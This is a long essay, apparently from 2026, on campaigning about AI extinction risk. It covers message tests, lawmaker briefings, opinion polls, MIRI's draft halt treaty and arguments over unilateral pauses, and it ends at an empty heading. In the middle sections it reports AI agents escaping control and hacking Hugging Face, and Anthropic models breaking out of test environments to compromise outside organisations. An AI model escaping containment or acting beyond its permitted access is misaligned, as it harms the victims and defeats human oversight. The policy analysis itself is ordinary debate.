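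The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by roughly a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophic ones.

This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines have a small effect in the intended direction and pose little threat to campaigns against other harms. It is less useful for judging MIRI's strategy, because a headline is much weaker than a book or an hour's conversation, and because Hoes and Gilardi did not test whether readers thought less of the people giving the warning. They measured support for regulation and willingness to sign a petition, but the article's main text gives no results for either.

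A test published two months after MIRI's book is much less encouraging for MIRI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) showed 1,063 Americans short messages on six themes. In each of fifteen rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs ranked first, and messages about children also did very well. Extinction ranked last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

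Trippenbach and colleagues had expected this result because people defend themselves against reminders of death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and engage more easily with dangers they can connect to their own lives. A parent can imagine a chatbot harming a teenager, but has no experience of anything like a superintelligence. The paper names the slogan "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" as a message that may catch people's attention and then make them turn away.

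However, their method can't show that the slogan fails. Someone may find a message about jobs more compelling than one about extinction and still find both persuasive. Forced choices measure which message people like best, but not whether any of the messages changed their minds. People may also misjudge what would get them to sign a petition.

The two sides also want different things from a message. Soares objected to focusing on familiar issues because laws about them would do little to stop superintelligence, so a popular message about jobs might not help him. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that worry about everyday harms makes AI a bigger political issue, which creates demand for stronger rules in general. That is plausible, but they tested only the first of these two claims. They did not ask participants whether concern about jobs made them more willing to restrict the most advanced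 AI.

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, a summary of an Oxford master's dissertation with 1,200 American participants, reports that fear and a credible message did the most to make people see AI as risky. Convincing people that regulation would work seemed even more important for winning their support for it. If that is right, a frightening message also needs a remedy that people believe would work, and a worldwide halt may be harder to believe in than a safety test.

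Political consultants have tested messages of this kind to help win elections. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) combined experiments on more than a thousand videos and found that populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than messages on other topics did. Its sample script includes a promise of a guaranteed job for anyone AI replaces and never mentions extinction. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, called the report a Democratic messaging document. That criticism doesn't invalidate the experiments, but they measured support for one party, and a message that helps one party could make it harder to pass laws that need votes from both.

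### Starting with jobs and ending with takeover

The consultancy Engagious tested scripts that combined familiar concerns about AI with more frightening ones. Groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women turned dials to show their reactions as they listened. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the most effective order began with present problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children. It then moved to AI systems escaping control, followed by future catastrophes, including AI that threatens people on its own, and ended with specific laws.

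In the first round, in July, the script supported its claims about catastrophe by quoting warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found the quotes fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. By the second round, in August, details of the attack on Hugging Face had come out, so Engagious replaced the quotes with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped and hacked the company. Most participants had never heard of the attack, and many were horrified. The claims about catastrophe, which had sounded like scaremongering in July, now seemed plausible to them.

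These were small discussion groups, and the consultants changed other parts of the script between rounds, including dropping the claim that AI makes people stupider and admitting that the danger sounded like Hollywood. The new example may therefore not be the only reason for the result. Still, the result makes sense, because a listener can dismiss a chief executive's warning as marketing more easily than an attack that has already happened.

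The tests partly support both sides. Engagious had guessed that it needed to start with everyday concerns, and that approach worked, which supports the gradual strategy that Soares rejects. But the groups also took a warning about AI taking control seriously when it came with a concrete example. Engagious also found that participants supported its proposed laws whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so a campaign for such laws may not need to persuade anyone about extinction. The laws included safety testing by the Department of Energy and a compulsory "kill switch", and fell well short of a halt.

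### What British lawmakers signed

Meetings with officials are closer than any survey to what MIRI wants to achieve, and ControlAI has the best records of such meetings. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) describes roughly the first six months of a campaign in Britain. She and her colleagues briefed members of both houses of Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They asked each member to support a statement in public, and one in three did.

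When ControlAI first showed the statement to a number of staffers and MPs, they all predicted that nobody would put their name to the word "extinction". But by February 2026, after 140 introductory briefings, the statement had over 100 supporters, García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She concludes that campaigners should ask how many people their feedback comes from before they weaken a message they care about.

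A lawmaker could sign the statement while doubting that AI will kill anyone, and without wanting a halt. The statement says, accurately, that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads "have stated" that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. It adds that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. ControlAI raised the idea of prohibiting superintelligence more directly as its relationships with lawmakers developed.

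The campaign shows that lawmakers will publicly associate themselves with the word "extinction", but not that a third of them accepted MIRI's view.

Its style of persuasion also differs from MIRI's. García Martínez advises against announcing that AI poses an extinction risk, because the listener will ask how, and an unknown campaigner lacks the authority to answer convincingly. Instead, she hands the lawmaker the 2023 statement and lets them read the signatories' names. If they suspect the executives of hyping their products, she points to scientists with nothing to sell and to employees who gave up millions of dollars in shares to speak freely. She also hears more ordinary doubts. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, and "not even very good ones", while a parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any project that was too dangerous.

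Nobody gave a comparable group of lawmakers a milder briefing, so a softer pitch might have persuaded even more. Lawmakers who accepted a meeting were probably more open to the subject than those who ignored the emails, and García Martínez at first looked for parliamentarians with an interest in AI. She points out that signatures are better evidence than polite remarks, because lawmakers rarely tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time.

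The success rate later rose to about 48.5%, with 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author. The two disclose that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI. They compared the campaign with eight others and found that it recruited unusually fast. ControlAI has averaged more than 90 parliamentarians a year, with about three people briefing British politicians, while Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature law, gained about 45 a year.

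Part of that speed came from momentum. García Martínez says that after 40 or 50 lawmakers had signed, they began introducing colleagues, and those who hadn't signed felt safer joining. She also credits outside events, especially sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress. If the 48.5% applies to all of the roughly 160 meetings, they produced fewer than 80 signatures, and the other supporters must have signed without being persuaded in a meeting. The first ten signatures are therefore better evidence of how convincing the briefing was than the later ones.

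Collecting signatures is also far from passing a law. lgonza reports two debates in the House of Lords and an amendment, sponsored by eleven MPs, that would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency. The Commons had not yet considered the amendment. Meanwhile, AI companies and their supporters had far more contact with ministers, who run the government. Public records for the same period show at least 530 meetings on AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI.

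AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* reports that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement in a September 2023 speech. Moments later she praised the voluntary rules that American AI companies had designed, and some months later she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI law. AlgorithmWatch thinks the warning served the companies' interests. A simpler reading is that an official can accept the warning without accepting any particular policy, which is also a problem for blunt campaigners.

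### What is known about Congress

The American evidence is much weaker. ControlAI says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025, but doesn't say how many it persuaded. lgonza counted only 18 members briefed in about nine months, along with staff from more than 90 offices.

As evidence, MIRI reported that members of Congress had found the book valuable, but it gave no names or numbers and made the claim in a 2025 post asking for donations. Harvard Law School's announcement of a talk by Soares, *A Conversation with Nate Soares* (2026), says that speakers in Congress and the House of Lords had cited the book. These citations show that people noticed the book, but not whether it changed their minds or whether a less alarming book would have put them off less.

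Other evidence from spring 2026 is mixed. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on Representative Dave Min's website, describes a congressional roundtable in April where the discussion turned to existential concerns. But members also brought up chatbots handling government data, fake pornography and military AI that might refuse an order to kill. Two weeks later, seven months after the book came out, Senator Bernie Sanders held a public forum on AI as a threat to humanity's existence. He is one of the politicians most sympathetic to the book's message, and he told the audience that there had been "no serious discussion about this existential threat" in the Senate.

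### Did the book change public opinion?

Detecting an effect of the book requires asking the same question before and after September 2025, as the Existential Risk Observatory has done. Since 2022 it has repeatedly asked about 300 Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century, and counted how many mention AI without prompting. According to its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the share was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025. It reached 34% in 2026, after a summer of AI incidents but before Coxon resigned.

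The share rose by nine points between the third survey, in April 2024, and the fourth, in December 2025. The book came out only three months before the fourth survey. From December 2022 to April 2024 the share had grown by half a point a month, and at that pace it would have reached 25% by December 2025 without any book. It actually reached 24%.

A different starting point gives a slightly better result for MIRI. If the first jump was a one-off reaction to ChatGPT, the normal pace was nearer a quarter of a point a month, and the share should have been about 20%. The four points above that could be due to the book, other events in 2025, or chance, since a survey of 300 people can easily be off by five points.

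The faster rise, ten points in less than a year, came later. Some of it may be due to MIRI's book, since a book's influence can spread slowly as people lend it to friends and journalists borrow its arguments. But the Existential Risk Observatory suspects that better AI and the summer's incidents were responsible. It also warns that 34% means little on its own, because some participants don't take the question seriously.

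Most Americans agreed with the warning well before the book appeared. In a July 2023 YouGov poll, 70% of voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% agreed with the same sentence and 26% disagreed. The most common reason for disagreeing was that other problems, particularly climate change, were more important. The two polls differed by eleven points on identical wording, which is a reason not to read much into small changes.

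Most Americans were worried about AI in early 2026 but did not consider it an urgent issue. Blue Rose Research found that 57% thought AI was advancing too fast and 69% expected AI smarter than humans to be mostly harmful, yet AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance. It had risen more than any other issue over the previous year, which is promising for campaigners, though voters may have been thinking mainly about their jobs.

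Worry about AI also doesn't necessarily lead to support for a halt. The AI Policy Institute (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters in June about competing approaches, and most preferred measures for deploying AI safely to either an outright ban or no rules. This doesn't prove that they would vote against a ban, because answers depend heavily on the options offered, and people are usually drawn to a middle one. The observatory's earlier studies found that people who are aware of the danger often support a government-ordered pause.

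### Coxon's resignation

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced in a post that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and he accused both of gambling with people's lives. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that the post drew 159 million views.

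Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon's argument was narrower than the headlines. Coxon said that the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure to compete, not that it was fake. He also said that researchers saw the danger and carried on because a rival would move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

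Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". His reply drew another 41 million views. The calls for a slowdown from AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees came in the same month. Anthropic had already said in June that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause frontier development temporarily.

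Politicians reacted too. Newton reports that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. The bill is close to what MIRI wants, but Newton thought it unclear whether it had much chance of reaching the president. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. He sent OpenAI a letter with 16 questions about the attack and its response, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026).

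The view count measures how often the post appeared on a screen, so it includes repeat views and views by people who thought Coxon was foolish. But no earlier warning about extinction had spread so widely so fast, and the post was about as blunt as MIRI's warnings.

### Why did people listen this time?

Neither the message nor the kind of messenger was new. Newton points out that Hubinger had been giving similar warnings for years, including in a 2022 talk in which he guessed that a powerful AI able to kill people would do so. In February 2026, another safety researcher had left Anthropic to study poetry, distressed by the pace of progress. That resignation drew only minor attention, which suggests that an insider's warning is not enough by itself to make the public react.

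Between February and September, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's own models broke out of their test environments and compromised at least three organisations. OpenAI's chief scientist published a warning just before Coxon's post. These events best explain the timing. The dial tests support this explanation, because an account of the Hugging Face attack made conservatives take catastrophe seriously several weeks before Coxon said anything. The observatory's rise to 34% supports it too, because it also came before his post. Hawley's investigation is about an incident and doesn't depend on any argument about superintelligence.

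But the incidents can't explain everything, because most people in the August groups had not heard of the biggest one. Somebody had to tell them about it and explain what it meant. Coxon was well placed to do that because he had helped to build the technology and was giving up his career in it. Altman and Amodei may say similar things, but they still sell the product, which is probably why conservatives distrusted them in July. Hubinger's reply made it hard to dismiss Coxon as one disgruntled employee.

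Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that warnings about AI failed to catch on for years, until events in 2026 made people more receptive. These included the attack on Hugging Face and breakthroughs such as OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Lambert's account is useful because he doesn't share the fear. He thinks extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, although he worries about AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure.

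Lambert also suspects that the post's spread was partly organised. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted, and Lambert guesses that Coxon also asked advocacy groups to publicise it. Daniel Kokotajlo happened to appear on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert calls this opportunistic coordination and ordinary practice, and thinks nobody foresaw how much attention the post would get. Soares knew of the plan in advance, but his advice to consider staying hardly suggests a publicity campaign.

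MIRI's years of work probably mattered most in shaping how people understood the events. After a summer of hacking, many people began to discuss extinction, when they could have concluded that AI companies needed better computer security. Lambert remarks that nobody knew in advance which views a newly worried public would adopt. By then the extinction argument had a bestselling book, prominent supporters and spokespeople whom journalists could call. Quiet research could not have supplied all of that. But MIRI shared this work with Hinton, Bengio, the Center for AI Safety and ControlAI, among others, and Coxon learned about the danger from inside the companies as well as from their critics.

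Soares could fairly say that blunt warnings were already available when people wanted them. His critics could answer that the warnings had made little difference to Congress until AI systems began to misbehave in public, and that a more moderate movement might have used the same moment to get a more moderate law passed. The events of one September aren't enough to establish who is right, because every kind of campaigner was speaking at once.

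## What to ask governments and companies for now

Once politicians began to take the danger seriously, campaigners had to tell them what to do about it. People who favor speaking plainly about extinction disagree on what to ask for. MIRI wants an international halt. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants compulsory testing and a slower pace. Others want the most careful AI companies to stop now, even if their rivals carry on.

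### MIRI's four paths

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (May 2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI's technical governance team compared four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. (Peter Barnett is not the Matthew Barnett who criticised MIRI's confidence.) They rated each path for four dangers. One is "lock-in", in which the world gets stuck with something terrible, such as a stable global dictatorship.

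| Path | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

On the light-touch path, governments mostly leave AI companies alone, much as they do now. Barnett and Scher doubt that this can last, because they expect governments to step in once AI matters to their military strength. They also expect companies to release powerful models openly, which would help terrorists make biological weapons.

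In a US national project, the government would race to build advanced AI and use it to take control of AI development everywhere. This resembles the old idea of a pivotal act, but carried out by a government instead of a laboratory. The government would have to stay ahead of other countries without provoking a war, keep its AI under control, and stop its own officials from using the AI to seize power.

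Countries could hold one another back by threatening to sabotage any AI project that gets too far ahead. This is awkward to arrange because each project's security must be strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough for rival governments to see inside and do damage.

MIRI's preferred path has two stages. Governments first build the off switch that MIRI was already asking for in 2024, meaning the laws, institutions and monitoring needed to halt AI development. At some point they use it, and the halt lasts until researchers have good reason to think they can continue safely, which could take decades. Barnett and Scher argue that even people who doubt the alignment problem should want the first stage, because the same monitoring would help against terrorism and other national security threats.

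The ratings are the two researchers' own judgements of how dangerous each path would be if the world took it. The paper lists the difficulty of getting governments to take it separately, as a drawback. This matters because a campaigner might do more good by pressing for a medium-risk path that governments would accept than for a low-risk one they would refuse. The off switch partly avoids this problem because governments would only have to prepare for a halt. But preparing would still take a lot of work. The paper lists about 400 open research questions across its four paths, some as basic as which chips governments would have to monitor during a halt.

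### What the draft agreement would ban

In November 2025 MIRI's technical governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a detailed version of the draft treaty that had accompanied the book, with commentary on each article. Two years earlier, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had drafted a worldwide moratorium, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. A proposal for a halt therefore existed within a year of ChatGPT's release, although MIRI had not made one by then.

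In MIRI's draft, the United States and China lead a coalition that tries to include every country. They are the first two members of its executive council, which acts only when its members all agree. The agreement limits how much calculation a developer may use to train an AI:

- Training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations are illegal.
- Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring, and may use only methods on an approved list.
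- Smaller runs need no permission.

The upper limit on training compute is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much to train. Companies could keep running existing models, but they could not train new ones on the scale of some already in use.

A limit on training would not hold for long by itself, as a reader of MIRI's 2024 communications strategy had pointed out. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year as methods improve. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 100 in a little over four years. The threshold for monitoring is 100 times lower than the cap on training, so by then an unmonitored run could match the capability of the largest run allowed today.

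The draft would also ban research into better ways of building frontier AI. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they think it is practical here because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it. Governments would interview those people, gather intelligence and encourage whistleblowers. The ban would exempt narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

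This is the hardest part of the agreement to enforce, and probably the hardest to win support for. Inspectors can count chips, but they can't easily tell whether a mathematician at home is working on a forbidden idea.

### Finding the chips and stopping cheats

No one could keep more computing power than that of sixteen Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their theoretical speed, they would need about two weeks to perform 10²² operations and about four years to perform 10²⁴, so someone with a small hidden cluster could break the rules only slowly.

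To find the chips companies have already bought, governments would combine sales records, electricity use, intelligence work, tips from whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Inspectors would need regular physical access at first, because devices that report a chip's activity remotely are not yet reliable enough. Scher and colleagues reject a voluntary register because China and America would each assume the other was hiding chips.

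Countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. If one of them still tried to build superintelligence, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means. This does not rule out the airstrikes Yudkowsky proposed in 2023.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks. The world would lose some benefits of better AI, America would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and investors would lose money. Governments could also abuse their power to track researchers and computers. They argue in the draft that superintelligence would threaten freedom far more, since between one and ten people might control it. That's a fair reply to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but it is less likely to reassure someone who shares Clark's worry about giving governments new powers.

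Because the agreement lets existing chips keep running, a country that walked out could restart quickly. Scrapping the chips and their factories might delay a restart by a decade or more, but would also take away the AI that people use now. *Is a "Hardwired Pause" of AI Possible?* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a later proposal that tries to avoid this choice, in a report from a group led by two Berkeley professors, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday. Under this plan, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models, and governments would gradually replace the old ones with chips that can only run approved models. The new chips would be of little use for training, even if stolen.

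The group concludes that such a pause could last at least ten years, provided that world leaders would prefer to pause if they could trust others to do the same. So the main obstacle may be political. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. But Grace's game showed that restraint looks rational only to leaders who believe in the danger, and Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025. In a separate statement, which Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on behalf of MIRI, Scher wrote that the policy world had only recently learned of the threat.

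### The case for smaller laws

In September 2026, Amodei called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but he doesn't want a halt. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he thinks companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

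He rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. In his view, the danger depends on how carefully people build and govern it, so laws should make them more careful. He proposed five principles:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test the models.
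- Independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.
- A company waits, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
- Developers may not go past certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

He also thinks governments should be able to block a model that poses an unacceptable risk, through a fixed procedure that prevents arbitrary decisions.

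Anthropic took some steps on its own. As Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported, the company had delayed a training run. It also promised to try a 14-day waiting period. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much such measures would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports these median delays:

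| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automating nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Anthropic's training delay lasted six weeks, but Lifland estimates that it postponed dangerous AI by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because the company's other research continued. All these estimates come from one very uncertain model, and the estimates for waiting periods assume that companies keep waiting throughout the fastest phase of progress. By these estimates, Amodei's waiting period would slow progress by months, while MIRI wants a delay of decades.

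Lifland supports the risk assessments, the outside tests and the evaluators. He thinks they fall short because making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and America's lead over China is much shorter than that. He wants America to pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that it is serious. America would then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. It would resume research only if China was determined to race, and then as slowly as it safely could.

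Smaller laws and an off switch conflict less than this argument suggests. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) separates three things the world needs: progress on safety, the ability to judge risk, and the ability to restrain AI development when safety requires it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity. Most of Amodei's proposals improve the ability to judge risk, while an off switch provides the ability to restrain development. A government needs both abilities, because it has to know when a model is dangerous and be able to stop it.

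### Would a compromise be worse than nothing?

In 2024 Duleba feared that political bargaining would weaken any law meant to prevent extinction. The draft agreement gives a more technical reason to worry, in response to readers who want a less demanding plan. If negotiators keep the limit on training but drop the limit on research, better methods will make the training limit useless. If they track only new chips, a government can hide enough old ones to cheat. If only America stops, the nearest Chinese company catches up in around six months, and a deal between those two countries alone might last a couple of years before somebody else caught up. A compromise that removes one burdensome requirement could therefore lose most of the benefit.

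Yet Scher and colleagues see value in some partial measures. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building between countries, then adding stronger rules as support grows. They also think a pause of only five years might reduce the risk substantially. Their position is more accommodating than MIRI's communications strategy, and it gives MIRI a reason to support Amodei's smaller laws as a first stage, if MIRI can do so without suggesting they are enough.

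According to *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a reply to Anton Leicht, who warned against building a popular movement, he expects that campaigning for a pause would most likely produce a "second best" version. He thinks this version, which would bind only one country and leave out essential parts such as export controls, would be worse than no pause. He also believes that AI is going fairly well, partly because democracies control the supply of chips, and that a pause would put this good position at risk. The reply disputes much of this. MIRI shares Leicht's fear of a weak deal, but it concludes that campaigners should ask for aqcomplete pause rather than follow his advice not to ask for one.

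Katja Grace is much less worried. Grace (2026) argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* that regulating AI too little would do vastly more harm than regulating it too much. She thinks badly designed rules often just slow things down by accident, which she doesn't consider a great loss. That seems right for rules that slow every developer, but it is less convincing for a rule that slows only the careful ones, which was the subject of a fierce argument that autumn.

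### "Against SURA"

After Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, some people in AI safety wanted others to follow him, and wanted the more careful companies to stop building powerful AI altogether. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, attacked this idea in the LessWrong essay "Against SURA" ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"). As he defines it, SURA holds that companies, employees and countries that take alignment seriously must stop even if they expect everyone else to continue, and it has no plan for what happens then.

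Alexander disagrees with SURA about what happens if a deal for America and China to pause together fails. He isn't against a pause. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, he had made fun of people who keep answering proposals for a joint pause by saying that China would race ahead while America paused.

*Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out Alexander's reasoning before disputing it. On this reasoning, Plan A, a global pause, is the best plan and worth working for, but it probably won't happen. Plan C covers everything else, and a large share of the good outcomes depend on it because the world will probably have to fall back on it. Plan C goes better if the leading companies employ people who care about alignment. If those people resign, or the most careful company closes its laboratory, Plan A may become slightly more likely, but Plan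 C becomes much more dangerous. Alexander thinks SURA may even make a global pause less likely.

Scher and colleagues make part of the same argument in MIRI's draft agreement, writing that if only the cautious stop, others will continue towards superintelligence. MIRI mainly demands a halt that covers every country, so Alexander's criticism applies to that demand only where its supporters treat stopping unilaterally as a duty.

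Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks anyone building something that might kill everyone has a first duty to stop, and needs a very good excuse to continue. Ideally, they would also tell everyone else to stop. He agrees with Alexander that a global pause may well fail and that it is important to prepare for this, and he calls this point the strongest part of the essay. But he doubts that the two plans conflict as much as Alexander thinks. Extreme versions of SURA could damage the fallback, but moderate ones would probably help it, because someone who resigns and raises the alarm may make both the public and the companies more careful.

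He also says the practical differences between them are smaller than they look. That seems true of employees. A large company loses little when one employee resigns, and Coxon's resignation drew enormous attention. It is riskier for a whole company to stop, because someone worse could take the lead.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander argued against the weakest kind of pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a better one, in which a leading company announces that it has stopped its largest training runs, and perhaps its smaller experiments on capability too. The company moves the staff to alignment and product improvement, so it doesn't have to dismiss anyone. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with rivals, and works on a common definition with others later. If no other company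 follows, it starts training again.

Alexander might reply that a company could promise to pause whenever its rivals do, but Irving denies that such a promise is easier to get. It is more complicated than an instruction like "Stop training on Monday" because the company would have to commit to acting on ambiguous signs of what its rivals are doing and how they might react. Companies don't usually act on evidence like that.

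### An example with two companies

A small example shows what these people disagree about. Suppose only two companies are close to superintelligence. One, called Careful, wants to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible. The other is called Rival. With invented numbers, the chance of catastrophe is 40% if both race, 50% if Careful stops and Rival goes on alone, and 10% if both stop until they know how to proceed safely. Instead of racing, Careful could choose:

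- **An indefinite pause.** It stops, whatever Rival does.
- **A limited pause.** It stops for a few months and resumes if Rival hasn't joined. By then it has lost some of its lead, so the risk is 42% instead of 40%.
- **A conditional pledge.** It keeps going but promises to stop if Rival agrees to stop too.

If Rival has a 25% chance of joining, a limited pause leads to a 10% risk a quarter of the time and a 42% risk otherwise, which averages 34%. The other results follow in the same way:

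| Chance that Rival joins | Both race | Indefinite pause | Limited pause | Conditional pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 50% | 42% | 40% |
| 10% | 40% | 46% | 39% | 37% |
| 25% | 40% | 40% | 34% | 33% |
| 50% | 40% | 30% | 26% | 25% |

An indefinite pause helps only if Rival is more than 25% likely to join. A limited pause helps if that chance is above about 6%, because Careful loses much less when a limited pause fails. This supports Irving's complaint that an argument against an indefinite pause doesn't refute the case for a limited one.

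Each row assumes that Rival is equally likely to respond to a promise and to an actual pause. On that assumption, the pledge looks best because it adds no risk if Rival refuses. Suppose instead that a promise has a 10% chance of persuading Rival, who suspects a trick, while an actual pause has a 25% chance because it is a visible sacrifice. The pledge then leaves a 37% risk and the limited pause 34%. But Rival might respond to a pause by waiting for Careful to give up. If that cut the limited pause's chance of persuading Rival below about 16%, the pledge would be better again.

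So the choice between them depends on whether stopping first makes Rival more willing to stop. A government forcing Rival to stop can also count as "Rival joins", so the effect of a pause on politicians matters too. Nobody has good evidence about either effect. In reality there are also more than two competitors, and one that refuses can spoil the result.

The answer also depends on how dangerous people think AI is, so two people who agree on how likely Rival is to join a pause could still give Careful opposite advice. A pessimist might put the risk at 95% if both race, 96% if Rival goes on alone and 20% if both stop. For that person, even an indefinite pause is worth trying if Rival has slightly more than a 1% chance of joining, because Rival going on alone adds only one percentage point of risk. An optimist might put the same risks at 5%, 10% and 4%, and would need to be more than 83% sure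 that Rival would join.

### Is the careful company really safer?

The example assumes that Careful's superintelligence would be safer than Rival's. If it wouldn't be, Careful gives up nothing by stopping, and Alexander's case against stopping unilaterally mostly fails.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, attacked this assumption in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Under Plan C, as he describes it, companies that care about alignment race to get as far ahead as possible. Just before AI becomes truly dangerous, they agree among themselves to pause and work on making one AI safe, then release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up. Buterin says this amounts to the cruder claim that America must dominate AI because Americans are the good guys. Everyone in a race can believe that about themselves. Alexander himself had once urged people to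 prefer methods, such as honest argument, that work better for those who are right than for those who are wrong, whereas racing works equally well for both.

The plan also requires a lead large enough to allow a slowdown. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, thinks Anthropic is in practice following a plan of this kind and expects its lead to be less than a month when it needs to use it. If Lifland is right that alignment needs many years of slower progress, a month would make little difference. Amodei rejects the description, writing that Anthropic's "race to the top" means setting an example that other companies copy, not building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

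*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes at length the comparisons Alexander used to answer Buterin. Alexander's first choice is still a pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. But if bargaining fails, he doesn't think the better side should surrender. He argues that nobody should tell Ukrainians to desert, even though war is evil, and that a country shouldn't give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs, terrible as those weapons are.

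Ben Pace offered different comparisons. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, so another group of citizens arms to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government should reward the second group or arrest it too. In another, a company that worked on AI safety starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than its competitor's.

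Ukraine's army doesn't risk killing everyone in the world when it fights, whereas Pace's groups all endanger the people they mean to protect. Alexander's comparisons are better if careful developers have a fair chance of controlling a superintelligence, and Pace's are better if no one does. The choice between them therefore depends on how hard alignment is, an old disagreement that rules about when to surrender can't settle.

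### The case against any pause

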